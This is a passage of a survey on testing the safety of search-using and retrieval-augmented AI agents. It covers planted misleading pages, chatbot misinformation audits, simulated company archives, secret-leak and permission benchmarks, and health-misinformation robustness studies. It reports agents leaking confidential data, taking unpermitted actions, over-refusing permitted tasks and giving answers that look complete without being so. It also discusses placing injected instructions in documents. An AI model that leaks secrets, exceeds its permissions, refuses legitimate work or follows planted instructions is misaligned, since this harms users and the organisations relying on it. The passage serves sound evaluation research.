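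Dong and colleagues can reasonably reply that several of their other choices were conservative. They planted only one page, did not ask for persuasive writing, and did not adapt the page to the agent. The page appeared only in the first search, so an agent could correct itself later. The failure rate rose when they planted the page in the third of three forced searches instead, and also when they made the page more persuasive. Putting the page last made little difference. GPT-4.1-mini's failure rate was 94.6% with the page at the top of the list and 90.1% with it in the middle.

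These choices make the page less effective than it could have been, but they don't affect how often an ordinary user would come across one. The researchers accept that the rate doesn't estimate how often agents fail in real use, but they say the test finds the lower bound of an agent's safety. That claim is too strong, because their own harder cases and more persuasive pages produced worse results.

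The exact figures are also less stable than they appear in the main results. GPT-4.1-mini's rate with tool calling is 77.8% there, about 74% in the experiment on the number of searches, and 66.6% in a comparison of search services. Dong and colleagues don't explain the difference. Changes in the real search results could account for some of it, but the rates fell only slightly when the team retested two models with the same planted pages eight days later.

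In the comparison of search services, GPT-4.1-mini's rate was 66.6% with Google, 69.1% with Jina and 66.9% with Tavily. This shows that the surrounding real pages made little difference. It does not show that the services are equally safe, because the software added the bad page after each service had filtered its results, so the test could not measure whether a service would have hidden the page.

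The planted page is still very useful to someone developing an agent. A test of 300 cases with Gemini 2.5 Flash cost $8.53, excluding searches, and $6.41 of that was for questions and pages that developers can reuse to test other agents. The researchers could show, for example, that a warning in the prompt about unreliable websites did little to reduce the failure rate, while a filter roughly halved it. A developer who waited for bad pages to appear in ordinary results would need far more questions to learn this.

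### Bad pages in ordinary search results

Dong and colleagues also examined search results without a planted page. GPT-4.1 wrote a plausible query for each of 1,000 imaginary users, and the researchers collected up to ten Google results per query. GPT-4.1 judged that 380 of the 8,933 results, or 4.3%, probably came from content farms or similar sites, which publish shallow articles stuffed with keywords to attract search traffic.

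If each result had an independent 4.3% chance of being such a site, the chance of at least one among five would be

$$1-(1-0.043)^5 \approx 0.197,$$

or about 20%. For ten results it would be about 36%. The true figures are probably lower, because content farms, like the hazardous documents on Wikipedia, probably cluster around certain subjects.

SafeSearch plants a page that makes the specific false claim or recommendation the case is about, and nobody knows how often a real search returns a page like that. The 20% is not that rate, because a content farm's article on protein powder may be badly written and full of advertisements but still accurate. Even a false article may be irrelevant to what the user needs to know. Multiplying 20% by GPT-4.1-mini's failure rate would therefore give a meaningless number.

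To see whether ordinary results change answers, the researchers asked Qwen3-8B 1,000 yes-or-no questions about health, with and without Google. The answer changed in 46 cases. They read these cases and found that the model had mostly become more willing to accept risky treatments, often after reading sources such as personal blogs. But they don't report how many answers would have changed if the model had answered twice without search, so search may not have caused all 46 changes. The model is also small, and a stronger one might have ignored the blogs.

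### Audits of deployed chatbots

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, regularly asks popular chatbots about false claims in the news. Many of the chatbots gained web search between August 2024 and August 2025. Over that period, the share of answers that repeated a false claim rose from 18% to 35%, and the share of questions the chatbots declined to answer fell from 31% to zero, according to NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025). NewsGuard blames web search for much of the increase, because it lets chatbots pick up propaganda and treat it as credible.

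The same figures also show an improvement. If declining to answer counts as a failure, the failure rate fell from 49% to 35% (NewsGuard press release, 2025), so correct answers rose from 51% to 65%. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) likewise notes that web access and fewer refusals made chatbots more accurate for some prompts. Among the questions the chatbots answered, the share of false answers rose from about 26% to 35%, so roughly half of the 17-point increase in the overall rate of false answers could come from answering questions they would previously have declined.

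The audit can't isolate the effect of search, because the models and the news changed as well. Perplexity was already a search product in 2024, yet its rate of false claims rose from 0% to 46%, the largest increase of all, while Mistral's stayed at 37% (Euronews, 2025). Monthly results also vary widely, which makes a difference of 17 points over a year hard to interpret. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) reported that chatbots repeated false claims 20% of the time, 15 points below the 35% result a month later, although the July audit covered 11 chatbots instead of 10.

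Part of the swing probably comes from the small number of claims. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), which found a rate of just over 28% in January 2026, tested ten claims. If one of them is a rumor that reliable outlets have not yet checked, many chatbots may fail on it.

In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard compared six web-connected chatbots with ordinary search. They wrote a neutral question and a leading question about each of 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). They also failed less often than the first page of search results. However, a page of results counted as a failure only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood, and written answers were judged by a different standard.

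The summaries that search engines put above their results did worse than the chatbots. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, Bing's failed on most, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. Google showed a summary for 27 of the 30 questions, but Bing showed one for fewer than half, so Bing's failure rate is based on only a handful of answers.

Google objected that the questions were rare and not representative of normal use. The objection is fair if the results are read as a general failure rate, since the testers chose each story because it was false and had spread online. But these were real falsehoods, and the search services had a chance to filter them out, which SafeSearch's planted pages don't allow. After NPR shared the failed questions with Microsoft, Bing stopped producing summaries for them, and Google said it had updated some of its answers, so anyone who repeats the test with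 the same questions will partly be measuring those corrections.

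## Company-style document stores

People write company documents for their colleagues, and a collection of these documents differs from the web in ways that affect which failures a safety test should check for.

In a company, new documents keep replacing old ones, but the old ones usually stay in the store. *WINSYN* (Sutradhar, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2026) describes a decision that someone introduces in an email and the team revises in a later discussion, before it appears in a ticket or a launch note. A search can return any of these documents, and some contradict each other. An email may use a project's codename without explaining it, because everyone on the thread knew what it meant.

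Near-duplicates are common too. *CoverSynth* (Sharma, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) includes legal documents sorted by client as one of its collections. The documents are so alike that a system can easily answer from the wrong client's file, which may breach confidentiality as well as give a wrong answer.

Unlike most web pages, a company file is open to some employees and closed to others. Checking the user's access rights is not always enough. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) gives the example of Alice, who uses an assistant to draft a reply to Bob. If the search checks only Alice's rights, the draft may include something Bob has no right to see.

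Most companies probably have little of the hazardous text found on the public web, although a chemical manufacturer or a security firm might have some. An assistant is more likely to cause harm by revealing secrets or personal data, giving advice based on the wrong policy, or following an instruction that somebody planted in a message.

### A simulated company

EnterpriseRAG-Bench, which Sun and colleagues published in May 2026, contains documents from an invented technology company called Redwood Inference. The largest of its nine document types are Slack conversations (about 275,000), emails (120,000), project tickets (35,000) and shared files (25,000). The other five are sales records, meeting transcripts, code reviews, support tickets and wiki pages.

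In one experiment, a language model wrote 100 documents from only an overview of the company. According to a judge model, over 40% of them closely resembled another document in the set, because the writing model kept reusing the same few themes. The share varied with the model and its settings, but the problem persisted throughout. In a collection of 500,000 documents, this repetition would fill the search results with near-copies that no employee had a reason to write.

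The researchers therefore gave the model much more guidance. They worked with a model to write a company overview, a list of major initiatives, an employee directory with roles and reporting lines, a folder structure for each type of document, and notes on what belongs in each folder. They then divided the initiatives into projects of about 100 documents each. When the model wrote a document, it could see a list of the project's other documents and open those that already existed.

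Doing this for the whole collection would have cost too much. For most of it, the researchers split each document type into topics and subtopics until no subtopic had more than 500 documents, and showed the model only the names of the other files in the same subtopic. This prevented the runaway duplication, but many of these documents mention employees who are not in the directory.

The added noise includes off-topic files, such as memes, and misfiled documents. Some misfiled documents are in random folders, while a model moved others to folders that were wrong but plausible. The second kind could be useful in a safety test, since putting a confidential file in a folder that everyone can open is a realistic way to leak it.

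Of the 500 questions, 175 are simple lookups and 125 use different words from the document that answers them. The rest require a system to combine documents, resolve contradictions or detect that the answer is missing. GPT-5.4 answered 68.8% of the questions correctly with BM25 and 51.4% with an embedding-based retriever. The researchers suspect that embedding models, which are trained mostly on public text, handle codenames and internal acronyms poorly.

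The benchmark measures whether an answer is correct and complete and whether the system found the right documents, but not whether the user was allowed to see them. A system that revealed any employee's salary to any other employee would lose no points as long as the figure was correct.

### How closely it resembles a real company

Sun and colleagues compared the simulated documents with real ones from Onyx, the company where most of them work, and with the web pages in *BrowseComp-Plus*. They turned the documents into vectors and measured cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and near 0 for unrelated ones. For 1,000 documents from each collection, they averaged the similarity to the ten nearest documents. They also sorted each collection into ten clusters by subject and compared random pairs within and across clusters.

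| Average similarity | Simulated company | Real company | Web pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the ten nearest documents | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| Within a cluster | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.29 |
| Across clusters | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.20 |

Based on the first row, both companies' documents seem to have many close neighbors, which makes it harder for a retriever to find the right one. But collection size may explain part of the difference from the web pages. The researchers found that similarity to the nearest documents rises as a collection grows, and *BrowseComp-Plus* has only about a fifth as many documents as the simulated company.

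The simulation resembles the real company less closely in the other rows. Its subjects are more alike than the real company's, which the researchers attribute to the model's difficulty in writing realistic off-topic material. They expected company data to divide into subjects more cleanly than web pages, with a wider gap between similarity within clusters and similarity across them. That gap is 0.20 in the real company, 0.11 in the simulated one and 0.09 in the web pages, so by this measure the simulation is closer to the web pages than to the real company.

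Sun and colleagues argue that the missing material hardly affects the difficulty of retrieval, because search systems easily discard it. It matters more for privacy, since the personal data in a company's messages often has little to do with its projects. A thread about a launch may turn into a conversation about someone's illness. The researchers acknowledge that their generated Slack threads rarely change subject like this.

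The comparison also involves only one real company, an AI software firm like the imaginary one. A hospital's or law firm's documents could look very different. Onyx sells enterprise search software, so it has a commercial interest in a benchmark that shows company documents are hard to search. The researchers did publish the data, the code and a list of flaws, including timestamps like 123456789 and company names based on "ACME".

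### Adding secrets

A tester who wants to measure leaks must decide in advance what counts as a secret. According to *Mind the Hook* (2026), an audit of privacy defenses, scoring is unambiguous when the tester knows the secrets and looks for exact matches. If the test covers any leaked name, the tester has to decide whether the names of companies and clinics count. The simplest secret to use is an invented code that appears nowhere else, so the model can't have learned it in training.

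Exact matching misses paraphrases. If the secret is a purchase price of $8.7 million, an answer that puts the price at "just under nine million" leaks it too. A tester can have a judge model check whether an answer reveals the fact in any wording, though the judge will make some errors.

*CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) used such a judge to test nine models on 125 simulated office tasks. In each task, an employee asks an agent to find information and send it to someone, such as a manager or a customer. The agent can retrieve four facts the recipient needs and four the recipient should not get. For example, a company in a negotiation should not reveal the price at which it would walk away. As in DeepStress, the agents did not all read the same text, because GPT-5.2 wrote the emails, chats and transcripts during the test.

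The agents revealed at least one secret in 15.8% to 50.9% of the tasks. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest rate, partly because it left much of the work undone, passing on only 53% of the facts that recipients needed. GPT-5 passed on 93% and revealed a secret in 27.8% of the tasks. When the researchers told it to withhold sensitive information, it revealed a secret in fewer tasks (21.3%) but also passed on fewer of the needed facts (81%). All nine models date from 2024 or 2025. The judge agreed with people only 83% to 91% of the time, so small differences mean little.

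The number of secrets also affects the score. GPT-5 revealed 11.2% of all the secrets in the test. If it had revealed each one independently, the share of tasks with at least one leak would have been

$$1-(1-0.112)^4 \approx 0.38,$$

or 38%. The measured 27.8% shows that leaks cluster in certain tasks. When Fu and colleagues raised the number of secrets from one to twelve, together with the number of needed facts, GPT-5 leaked in more of the tasks but revealed a smaller share of the secrets. A tester should therefore report both rates and say how many secrets each task contains.

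An agent can also leak private information through its web searches, before it writes an answer. *MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that search both private company files and the web. Its 1,001 tasks combine simulated files from three companies with the pages of *BrowseComp-Plus*, and most require a fact from a private file to find the right web page. Another model then tries to infer what the private files contain from the web queries alone. In one example, an agent searches twice for a supermarket's growth in online traffic in 2020 and then for something involving 15%. Each query looks harmless, but together they suggest that the traffic grew by 15%.

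The small model Qwen3-4B leaked private information in 34.0% of the tasks. Training that rewarded only success raised the share of tasks it solved from 48.7% to 59.3%, but also raised the leak rate to 51.8%. Training that also penalized leaks reduced the leak rate to 6.5% and kept nearly all of the improvement in tasks solved. These rates depend heavily on which model looks for leaks. When Claude Opus 4.7 was used on 100 of the tasks, the leak rate was 52.0% before training and 14.3% after the training that penalized leaks.

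### Adding user permissions

To test access rights, a tester has to give each document a list of permitted readers and then ask each question as several different users. EnterpriseRAG-Bench has an employee directory to start from, but many documents mention people who aren't in it, so assigning rights by folder would probably be easier than by author.

Here too, the score should separate exposure (how often the search passes a forbidden document to the model) from susceptibility (how often the model then reveals what is in it). Otherwise, a model may appear to protect forbidden content only because the search rarely retrieved any.

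*MemArena* (2026), a test of personal assistants rather than company ones, found this problem in its own results. Most answers to people who should not get a protected fact did not reveal it, but usually because the assistant did not have the fact. When the researchers gave models the relevant records directly, the models revealed the fact 75% to 99% of the time and refused in only 2 of 1,095 cases.

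Blocking documents before they reach the model is therefore important. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of defenses for RAG, cites a study in which access rules inside the database cut leaks between customers from 0.2% to zero over 1,000 queries. If both rates come from 1,000 queries, leaks fell from two to none, and a true leak rate of about 0.3% could still produce none in 1,000 queries. Filters that interpret text did worse. One for confidential information caught only about 74% of cases when users left out the project's name. Database rules also depend on correct labels, so a test should include some files with the wrong access rights.

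In many companies, agents can also act on what they read. *DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) tests this with pairs of tasks in which a request is allowed in one version and forbidden in the other. In one pair, a supervisor asks an agent to approve a payment of 86,400. The supervisor's usual limit is 100,000, but a notice lowers it to 50,000. The notice is already in force in the forbidden version and takes effect later in the allowed one. The test system deliberately lacks a check that would block the forbidden action. Software inspects what the agent did, so the main scores do not depend on a judge model.

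The benchmark has 375 task versions, and each of 12 models was run three times on every version. The table shows results for seven of the models. The last column gives the share of pairs in which the model avoided harm in the forbidden version and completed the permitted one.

| Model | Avoided the forbidden action | Completed the permitted task | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 6 Astra | 99.1% | 84.2% | 83.3% |
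| Gemini 4 | 98.2% | 94.2% | 92.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96.3% | 92.7% | 89.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 93.8% | 95.7% | 90.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 91.1% | 83.8% | 76.0% |
| GPT 6 Luna | 86.1% | 76.7% | 64.6% |
| Seed 2.1 Turbo | 62.7% | 90.6% | 56.3% |

GPT 6 Astra tied for first among the 12 models at avoiding forbidden actions, but came fifth when both versions counted. A test with only forbidden requests would not have shown this drop, and an agent that refused everything would get a perfect score on it.

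In a follow-up with six models, Zhao and Lin also removed the records that showed whether an action was allowed. The agents went ahead in 10.3% of runs, compared with 3.5% when the records showed that they had no permission. Four privacy tasks account for 61 of the 100 runs in which agents went ahead without the records. In one of these tasks, the agent needed to know how many customer records had already been sent abroad, but it went ahead without that number in 26 of 36 runs. Without the four tasks, the gap shrinks to 1.8 percentage points and could be due to chance. The weakness may therefore be limited to certain kinds of rule, but testers who supply complete permission records will not detect it.

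An assistant can give a misleading answer even when access control works perfectly. *Partial Evidence Bench* (Tallam, 2026) describes an assistant reviewing a company takeover. The documents it can open support going ahead with caution, while a file it can't open reveals an uninsured liability that should stop the deal. Nothing leaks, but the user may believe the assistant has seen everything. In 58 of the benchmark's 72 tasks, the system can't open important evidence, and it fails if its answer looks complete and doesn't correctly report the gap. In early runs, GPT-4o failed about one of the 21 takeover tasks with missing evidence, while a small Claude model failed often.

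### Adding conflicting policies and planted instructions

Sun and colleagues already include near-copies with altered facts and 20 questions about contradictions. For a safety test, the tester would also have to mark which version is current and choose policies where the old answer does harm, such as a withdrawn procedure for handling chemicals. The tester should score answers based on the current policy, answers based on the old one, and answers that point out the conflict separately.

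*LayerRAG-Bench* (Shams, 2026) uses a small company-style collection with a current and an outdated document for each of 80 policies. A retriever that took account of dates and status put the right document first for 89.6% of the questions, compared with 48.3% without that information. When both versions were available, nine commercial models still gave a correct and properly supported answer about 90% of the time. However, the metadata included each version's answer, which may have made the task easier.

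Checking whether an answer matches the retrieved documents, a common test of RAG systems, helps little when those documents are the wrong ones. When Shams gave the models documents from the wrong user session, 77.6% of their answers were supported by those documents but wrong. For example, one answer gave a 45-day deadline as 30 days.

*LayerRAG-Bench* also shows how not to grade permissions. Its main score counts every refusal as a failure, so all nine models scored zero when they had no right to see the document, even though refusing was correct. In a smaller experiment with one model, Shams added a second score that credits refusals when the evidence is unusable. Extra controls raised that score from 36 to 72 out of 72, while the main score barely changed.

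Planted instructions need different scoring, based on system logs that show whether the agent carried out the instruction. The score should also record whether the agent told the user. Anyone who can email a company or open a support ticket may be able to put text into its collection, so a tester should place the instructions in documents that outsiders could really have written. Ordinary emails also contain many legitimate requests, and the test should include some to catch agents that ignore every request. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that attackers in a public competition succeeded in 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts, depending on which of 13 models they faced. Those agents used tools, wrote code or operated computers, so the rates may differ for company search.

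### Real archives, private copies and simulations

The best-known real archive is the email of Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001. *LeakDojo* (2026) uses a version with 577,401 records, and *Private Retrieval Augmented Generation via Random Projection* (2026) also measures leaks on it. Anyone can download the archive and repeat a test, and its emails contain digressions that generated ones lack. But the emails are about 25 years old, include no modern chat or tickets, and concern real people who never agreed to take part in an experiment. Because the archive has been public for so long, many models have probably trained on it, so a name in an answer may come from training rather than from the retrieved emails.

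A test's records should state exactly which archive the test used. One collection in *Mind the Hook* consists of invented emails that use the surnames of Enron executives. The software produced these emails after failing to find the requested dataset, and the paper warns that they are not real Enron mail.

Newer archives are valuable and hard to share. In August 2026, Google won a bankruptcy auction for Spirit Airlines' emails, chats and documents (Bomey, 2026, *Google pays $10M for Spirit Airlines emails, chats, documents*). A judge approved the $10 million sale in November (Smalley, 2026, *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines' data to Google*). Google wants the data, which includes an estimated 100 million emails, for training models. After protests from the flight attendants' union and 121 federal lawmakers, it agreed to exclude health data, drug-test results and disciplinary records,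 and to remove identifying details. Testers using an archive with those details removed would have to add invented personal data to test for privacy leaks.

A company that tests its own assistant can use a private copy of its documents, which has the company's actual jargon, disorder and access rights. It should copy the documents and the access rights on the same day, because both change. Outsiders can't check the results. The test also creates new risks, because the copy and the logs contain real secrets and an outside judge model would receive some of them.

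Such a company may also have no test questions. Sharma and colleagues generate them from the documents and keep only those whose supporting quotes appear word for word in the source. They also generate questions that can't be answered from the documents. On one public collection, all 12 retrieval systems found every required document for 91% of the human-written questions but only 12% of the generated ones. The harder questions reveal more differences between systems, but they don't measure how often the company's own employees would get a bad answer.

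A simulated company avoids most of the privacy problems, and a tester can publish it, repeat the test exactly and generate new secrets when the old ones become known. However, someone has to invent everything in it, including the relationships between documents. Sutradhar and colleagues do this by planning months of work for more than 20 employees and writing a diary for each task and day before generating any emails. The correct answers also come from the diaries. Some plans still mentioned events before they happened, so the researchers needed checks to catch them, and they did not try to match the style or statistics of real email.

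## Hazardous text: real pages, generated substitutes and safe handling

A tester who uses real web pages needs to know how many of them are hazardous. Published estimates of harmful content in ordinary web collections vary from about 2% to almost 18%, mostly because researchers count different things.

### How much ordinary collections hold

In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to sort a million pages each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb. A page was "toxic" if it promoted harm or gave instructions for it, "topical" if it discussed a harmful subject without promoting it, and otherwise safe. Toxic pages made up 4.1% of the Common Crawl sample, 3.9% of FineWeb's and 2.1% of C4's. FineWeb's filters seem to have made little difference, while C4's filter for offensive words may explain its lower figure. Topical pages were more common, at 3.4% to 10.6%.

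These figures are a poor estimate of the share of text that is hazardous. About half of the toxic pages from Common Crawl were sexual and others were hateful, and such pages don't necessarily help anyone do harm. The figures also leave out text that is dangerous but neutral in tone, because Mendu and colleagues classify pages by intent. They label tutorials on ethical hacking as topical rather than toxic, and would probably do the same with the Wikipedia articles on malware that An and colleagues found hazardous.

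In *What's in the Box?* (2021), Luccioni and Viviano found hate speech and sexually explicit material in Common Crawl even after filtering. *Multimodal datasets* (2021) reports that they put the share of hate speech at 4.0% to 5.2%, or 17.8% when they counted every page with at least one hateful phrase. The higher figure would include a news report that quotes a slur. *Multimodal datasets* also cites an audit of a billion Common Crawl addresses that classed 155 million as sensitive under EU privacy law. That category includes subjects such as health and religion, so it is relevant to privacy tests but has little to do with dangerous instructions.

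The choice of model can change the count as much as the definition does. Mendu and colleagues tested their sorting instructions on 491 pages that two experts had labeled. With GPT-4o, 87% of the pages flagged as toxic were toxic (the precision), and 79% of the toxic pages were flagged (the recall). Dividing recall by precision gives the number of pages a model flags, rightly or wrongly, for each toxic page in the collection. For every 100 toxic pages, GPT-4o would flag about 91 pages, Gemini 2 Flash 72, Gemma 2 27B 32, and a version of DeepSeek's R1 only 6. The researchers had tuned the instructions for GPT-4o, so the comparison favors it. But a tester who reused the instructions with a different model could easily report several times fewer toxic pages than a collection contains.

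GPT-4o had trouble with news reports that describe hateful statements without endorsing them. Such errors matter because topical pages outnumber toxic ones. If 10% of a collection is topical and 4% is labelled toxic, mislabelling one topical page in ten as toxic would account for a quarter of the toxic labels.

### The TREC health collections

A tester who knew the exact share of pages that are hazardous still would not know how often a search returns them. For false medical advice, the best evidence on this comes from TREC's 2020 and 2021 competitions on health misinformation. Participants had to rank pages with correct advice above pages with wrong advice.

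The 2020 collection contains news articles that Common Crawl gathered from January to April of that year, and its questions concern COVID-19 (Chaves Lima, Wright and colleagues, 2021, *University of Copenhagen Participation in TREC Health Misinformation Track 2020*). The 2021 collection is the version of C4 without quality filters. Its questions cover other conditions; one is whether an ankle brace helps heal Achilles tendonitis. Each question has an answer based on medical evidence, and assessors judged pages for usefulness, credibility and correctness.

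Zhang, Naderi and colleagues (2022), in *DS4DH at TREC Health Misinformation 2021*, report how closely each search system's ranking resembled an ideal ranking of the helpful pages and, separately, an ideal ranking of the harmful ones. TREC's BM25 baseline, an ordinary keyword search, scored 0.122 for helpful pages and 0.144 for harmful ones, so it slightly favored the harmful pages. The system with the lowest harmful score, 0.022, scored only 0.006 for helpful pages. A test that counted only harmful pages would have ranked this system first, although it avoided them mostly by failing to find anything useful.

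### Real falsehoods and generated ones

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025) used the TREC pages to measure how much a single document changes a model's answer. They kept only questions with at least one clearly helpful page and one clearly harmful one, which left 22 of 46 questions from 2020 and 27 of 35 from 2021. They took up to ten pages of each kind per question, for a total of 422 helpful and 296 harmful pages. The harmful pages are wrong, but the TREC assessors found them credible, so the set leaves out crude fakes.

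The team added 2,532 generated documents from *Adversarial Attacks against Neural Ranking Models via In-Context Learning* (Bigdeli, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025). These come in six kinds, with one document of each kind for every helpful page. Language models produced two kinds by rewording harmful pages and a third by reversing the facts in helpful pages. They produced two more by imitating harmful pages, either on the same question or on other questions. For the last kind, the models had only the question and the wrong answer to argue for.

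Six models then answered the questions, given one document at a time: GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Phi-4, Llama-3 8B and a small model derived from DeepSeek-R1. Gemini 2.0 Flash judged whether each answer matched the medical evidence. GPT-4o-mini repeated the judging, and its verdicts mostly agreed with Gemini's. The table shows how often answers from two of the models matched the evidence on neutrally worded questions.

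| Document | GPT-4.1, 2021 | GPT-5, 2021 | GPT-4.1, 2020 | GPT-5, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 81.6% | 86.3% | 86.3% |
| Helpful page | 98.2% | 98.7% | 95.3% | 94.8% |
| Harmful page | 37.7% | 43.4% | 70.3% | 80.2% |
| Generated: harmful page, rewritten | 60.7% | 55.9% | 86.0% | 90.7% |
| Generated: harmful page, paraphrased | 62.9% | 57.7% | 83.4% | 85.5% |
| Generated: helpful page, facts reversed | 34.5% | 37.1% | 78.8% | 82.9% |
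| Generated: imitation, other questions | 20.5% | 25.3% | 59.6% | 73.6% |
| Generated: imitation, same question | 6.1% | 6.5% | 39.9% | 59.1% |
| Generated: from the wrong answer alone | 4.4% | 2.6% | 19.2% | 31.1% |

The other four models behaved similarly. On the 2021 questions, the six models' answers matched the evidence in 34% to 43% of cases when the models were given a harmful page, and in less than 5% when they were given a document generated from the wrong answer alone.

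Replacing real harmful pages with generated ones could make GPT-4.1 look much safer or much more dangerous than it is with real misinformation. On the 2021 questions, it failed to match the evidence in 62% of cases with a real harmful page, and in 37% to 96% of cases with generated documents, depending on the kind of document.

Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that documents written from scratch are more fluent and persuasive, while reworded ones keep the weaknesses of the original pages. But this doesn't explain why the reworded documents did less damage than the originals. A likelier reason is that the model that reworded them toned down or dropped the false claim.

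Bigdeli and colleagues have some evidence that this happens with another kind of document. They asked GPT-4o whether generated documents argued for the intended false answer. Of the documents that GPT-4o itself wrote by imitating pages on other questions, 85.2% did so for the 2021 questions, but only 67.9% for the 2020 questions. For a DeepSeek model's documents, the figures were 75.1% and 31.1%. A model that always followed its documents would do well on a test that used them, because many of them don't argue for the intended false answer.

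Amirshahi and colleagues think models did better on the 2020 questions than on the 2021 questions because their safety training emphasized COVID-19. Failed forgeries could account for some of the difference, but GPT-4.1 also did much better with the human-written harmful pages from 2020 than with those from 2021 (70.3% against 37.7%). The type of page may matter too, since the 2020 pages are news articles and the 2021 pages come from the web at large.

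The wording of the question affected the answers even without documents. When the user assumed the wrong answer, GPT-4.1 matched the evidence on 66.7% of the 2021 questions, compared with 88.9% for neutral wording. Amirshahi and colleagues' tables include exceptions to their claim that models always do best when the user's assumption is correct. For example, with a helpful page on the 2020 questions, GPT-5 did worst (86.0%) when the user was right.

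The score also counts all errors equally. Some of the 2021 questions are about home remedies, such as duct tape for warts and toothpaste for pimples, where a wrong answer would probably do little harm.

### How far 49 questions can go

Without documents, GPT-4.1 answered 24 of 27 questions correctly (88.9%), so each question is worth almost four percentage points. The results with documents are less precise than they look. For the 2021 harmful pages, the published 95% confidence interval around 37.7% (30.9% to 45.1%) treats all 175 pages as independent, but pages about the same remedy will probably lead to similar answers. In the extreme case, if every page on a question led to the same answer, the effective sample size would be 27 and the interval would run from about 19% to 56%.

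The true uncertainty is somewhere between these extremes. The drop from 88.9% is large enough to be real at either extreme, but the small difference between harmful pages and helpful pages with reversed facts could be due to chance.

The generated documents also weight the questions differently from the human-written ones. Each helpful page has one generated document of each kind, so a question with ten helpful pages and two harmful ones counts five times as much in the generated conditions as in the human-written one. Averaging within each question first would make the comparison fairer.

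### When good and bad pages appear together

Most pipelines pass several documents to the model, so Amirshahi and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 with various mixtures of documents. The next table shows results for the most damaging kind of generated document, on 2021 questions in which the user's assumption was correct.

| What GPT-4.1 received | Matched the evidence |
|---|---|
| One false document | 1.7% |
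| Eight false passages and two helpful ones | 4.3% |
| One false document and one helpful page | 39.1% or 45.0%, depending on the order |
| Two false passages and eight helpful ones | 100% |

A test with one document can therefore greatly exaggerate how often a false page misleads a system that also retrieves good ones, because the model in the test can compare the page only with its own memory. If a search returns mostly false pages, though, the result with one document is about right. Testers need to know how many of the retrieved documents support the false claim, which they can't learn from the exposure rate because it counts one bad document in ten the same as eight.

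A single helpful page was not enough to offset a harmful one. GPT-4.1 matched the evidence on 92.5% of these questions with no documents, about twice as often as with one helpful and one harmful document. Helpful pages are also of limited use if they don't address the false claim. In SafeSearch, GPT-4.1-mini usually followed the planted page even though real search results came with it.

The tests with ten passages are even smaller than the others. Their percentages are consistent with 16 questions from 2020 and 23 from 2021, not 22 and 27. Even with a perfect score on 23 questions, the true failure rate could be as high as 12%.

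In another experiment, the ranking model MonoT5 chose the top ten passages from all the documents. More than 90% of these passages came from generated documents, and GPT-4.1 matched the evidence on only 13.0% of the neutral 2021 questions. The researchers conclude that retrieval is the main weak point of RAG systems. However, 77% of the 2021 documents were generated, so even a random choice would probably have returned many false passages. Real searches rarely start with six generated documents for every helpful one.

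In *HealthContradict*, Zhang, Bornet and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test with 920 pairs of contradictory documents on 81 health questions. GPT-4.1-mini answered 80.2% correctly without documents and 42.3% with only the incorrect document. With both documents, it answered 83.3% correctly when the correct one came first and 78.8% when it came second. Adding the correct document therefore brought accuracy back close to its level without documents. Amirshahi and colleagues found a much weaker recovery with their pairs, perhaps because their generated documents argued directly for the wrong answer.

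Document order had a large effect on GPT-4o, which got 94.5% right with the correct document first and 81.1% with it second. In the pairs with GPT-4.1, the effect was smaller and went the other way. A test with conflicting documents should therefore use both orders, and it should also balance the correct answers. In HealthContradict, the correct answer is "no" in 73.5% of cases, so a model that always answered "no" would score close to the 77.5% that GPT-4o got without documents.

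### Whether retrievers favor generated text

To find out which retrievers have the preference for generated text that can distort the exposure rate, *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* compares 13 of them on 14 datasets that pair human-written passages with generated versions of the same content. The measure covers the top five results:

$$\Delta = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i\, x_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i}, \qquad w_i = \frac{1}{\log_2(1+i)}$$

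Here $x_i$ is 1 if the result at rank $i$ is human-written and −1 if it is generated. The weights make the first result count about two and a half times as much as the fifth. $\Delta = 0$ means no preference, and the generated share of the weighted results is $(1-\Delta)/2$.

Five of the retrievers were trained on relevance labels, which mark the passages that answer a search query. All five favored generated text on every dataset, although some of the differences could be due to chance. The other eight gave mixed results. On Climate-FEVER, a set of claims about climate change, generated passages made up 66% of the weighted top five with the retriever ANCE but only 18% with BCE. Switching retrievers could therefore greatly change the exposure rate for planted pages, even with the same documents.

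The preference for generated text seems to come from training on relevance labels. Three retrievers that had not learned from such labels all shifted toward generated text after the researchers trained them on MS MARCO, a large set of labeled search queries. Contriever's generated share on MS MARCO, for example, rose from 36% to 49%. Like generated text, passages labeled as relevant tend to have more predictable wording and more specific vocabulary than other passages, so a retriever may learn to treat this style as a sign of relevance. But the measured link between predictable wording and a retriever's scores is weak, so other features of the text probably matter too.

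Bigdeli and colleagues used four ranking models to measure how often false documents outranked helpful pages on the same question. The reworded harmful pages often did so less than half the time, and in many cases less often than the human-written originals. Documents with reversed facts outranked the helpful pages 59% to 72% of the time, imitations of pages on other questions about 90%, and documents written from the wrong answer alone up to 99%.

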